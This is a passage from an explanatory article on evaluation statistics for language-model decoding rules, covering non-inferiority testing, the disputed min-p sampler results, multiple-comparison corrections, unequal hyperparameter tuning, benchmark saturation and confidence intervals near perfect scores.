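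Kaplan's study is a good example to follow. It fixed a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, then compared two samples from the unmodified model to confirm that the method showed no difference where none existed. It also tested a technique that provably leaves the output distribution unchanged, which exposed two bugs in the software. The equivalent for a logit rule is to run the same code with the strength set to zero. The study also included settings known to do damage, to confirm that the test could detect a real loss. For JSON, a multiplicative penalty of 1.3 could be such a setting.

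### Many comparisons and unequal tuning

The evidence for min-p sampling shows what can go wrong when researchers run many comparisons. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The 2024 paper that introduced it reported that it gave better quality and diversity than other samplers, but *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed that paper's data and disputed that finding.

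The original min-p paper said that people consistently rated min-p above top-p across all settings, but its significance test had pooled the settings. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with top-p and with plain sampling, testing quality and diversity separately at each of three temperatures. Five of the 12 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. With 12 independent tests and no real differences, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive, so they corrected for multiple tests, and only one comparison remained significant.

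In a test scored by a language model, min-p was also tuned over about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a large sweep on GSM8K and compared the best score from an equal number of settings for each sampler. Min-p's advantage largely disappeared, although it still scored higher on two of 12 models with a second prompt format. The min-p team added ratings that the paper had left out and ran a new study with human raters. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p did better in the new study only at settings where every sampler's output was worse.

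Unequal tuning can also hide harm, so a developer who tunes a rule's strength should tune the baseline equally, using questions kept out of the final test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to any number of conditions, which suits studies that compare several strengths at once.

Correcting for multiple tests makes a real loss harder to detect, which is a problem when looking for one damaged ability among many. Kübler and colleagues offer a test based on the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss. When they stored Llama-3.1-8B's weights at 8 bits, the pooled result over six benchmarks showed no significant loss (p = 0.21), but this test detected one (p = 0.014). A developer who wants to claim that a rule is safe can instead require it to pass a non-inferiority test on every ability. This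 needs no correction, because the developer can't make the claim if the rule fails even one test.

### Questions that are too easy or too hard

More questions won't help if the rule can't change the answers, as when a mild watermark is used with greedy decoding on facts the model knows well. Tests tend to become this easy as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to separate. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined showed saturation. *SimGuide* (2026), which tests planning around a user's preferences, separated all five pairs of conditions with Llama 3.3 70B, three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often got perfect scores.

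Ordinary error bars also fail when a model scores near 100%. If it gets all 30 problems right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

If the unmodified model scores near zero on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show much of a loss, and the low score may be the scorer's fault. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a mathematics benchmark for Llama-3.3-70B because a parsing problem left even the unmodified model with almost no correct answers.

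The most useful questions are those the unmodified model gets right on some runs and wrong on others. If the model is so strong that too few such questions remain, the evaluator can compare the reasoning behind its correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that judging pairs of such responses helped predict a model's capability, but helped less on questions that more of the strong models had solved. With an open model and one-token answers, the probability of the right token is a more direct measure, because a rule can lower it without changing the greedy answer.
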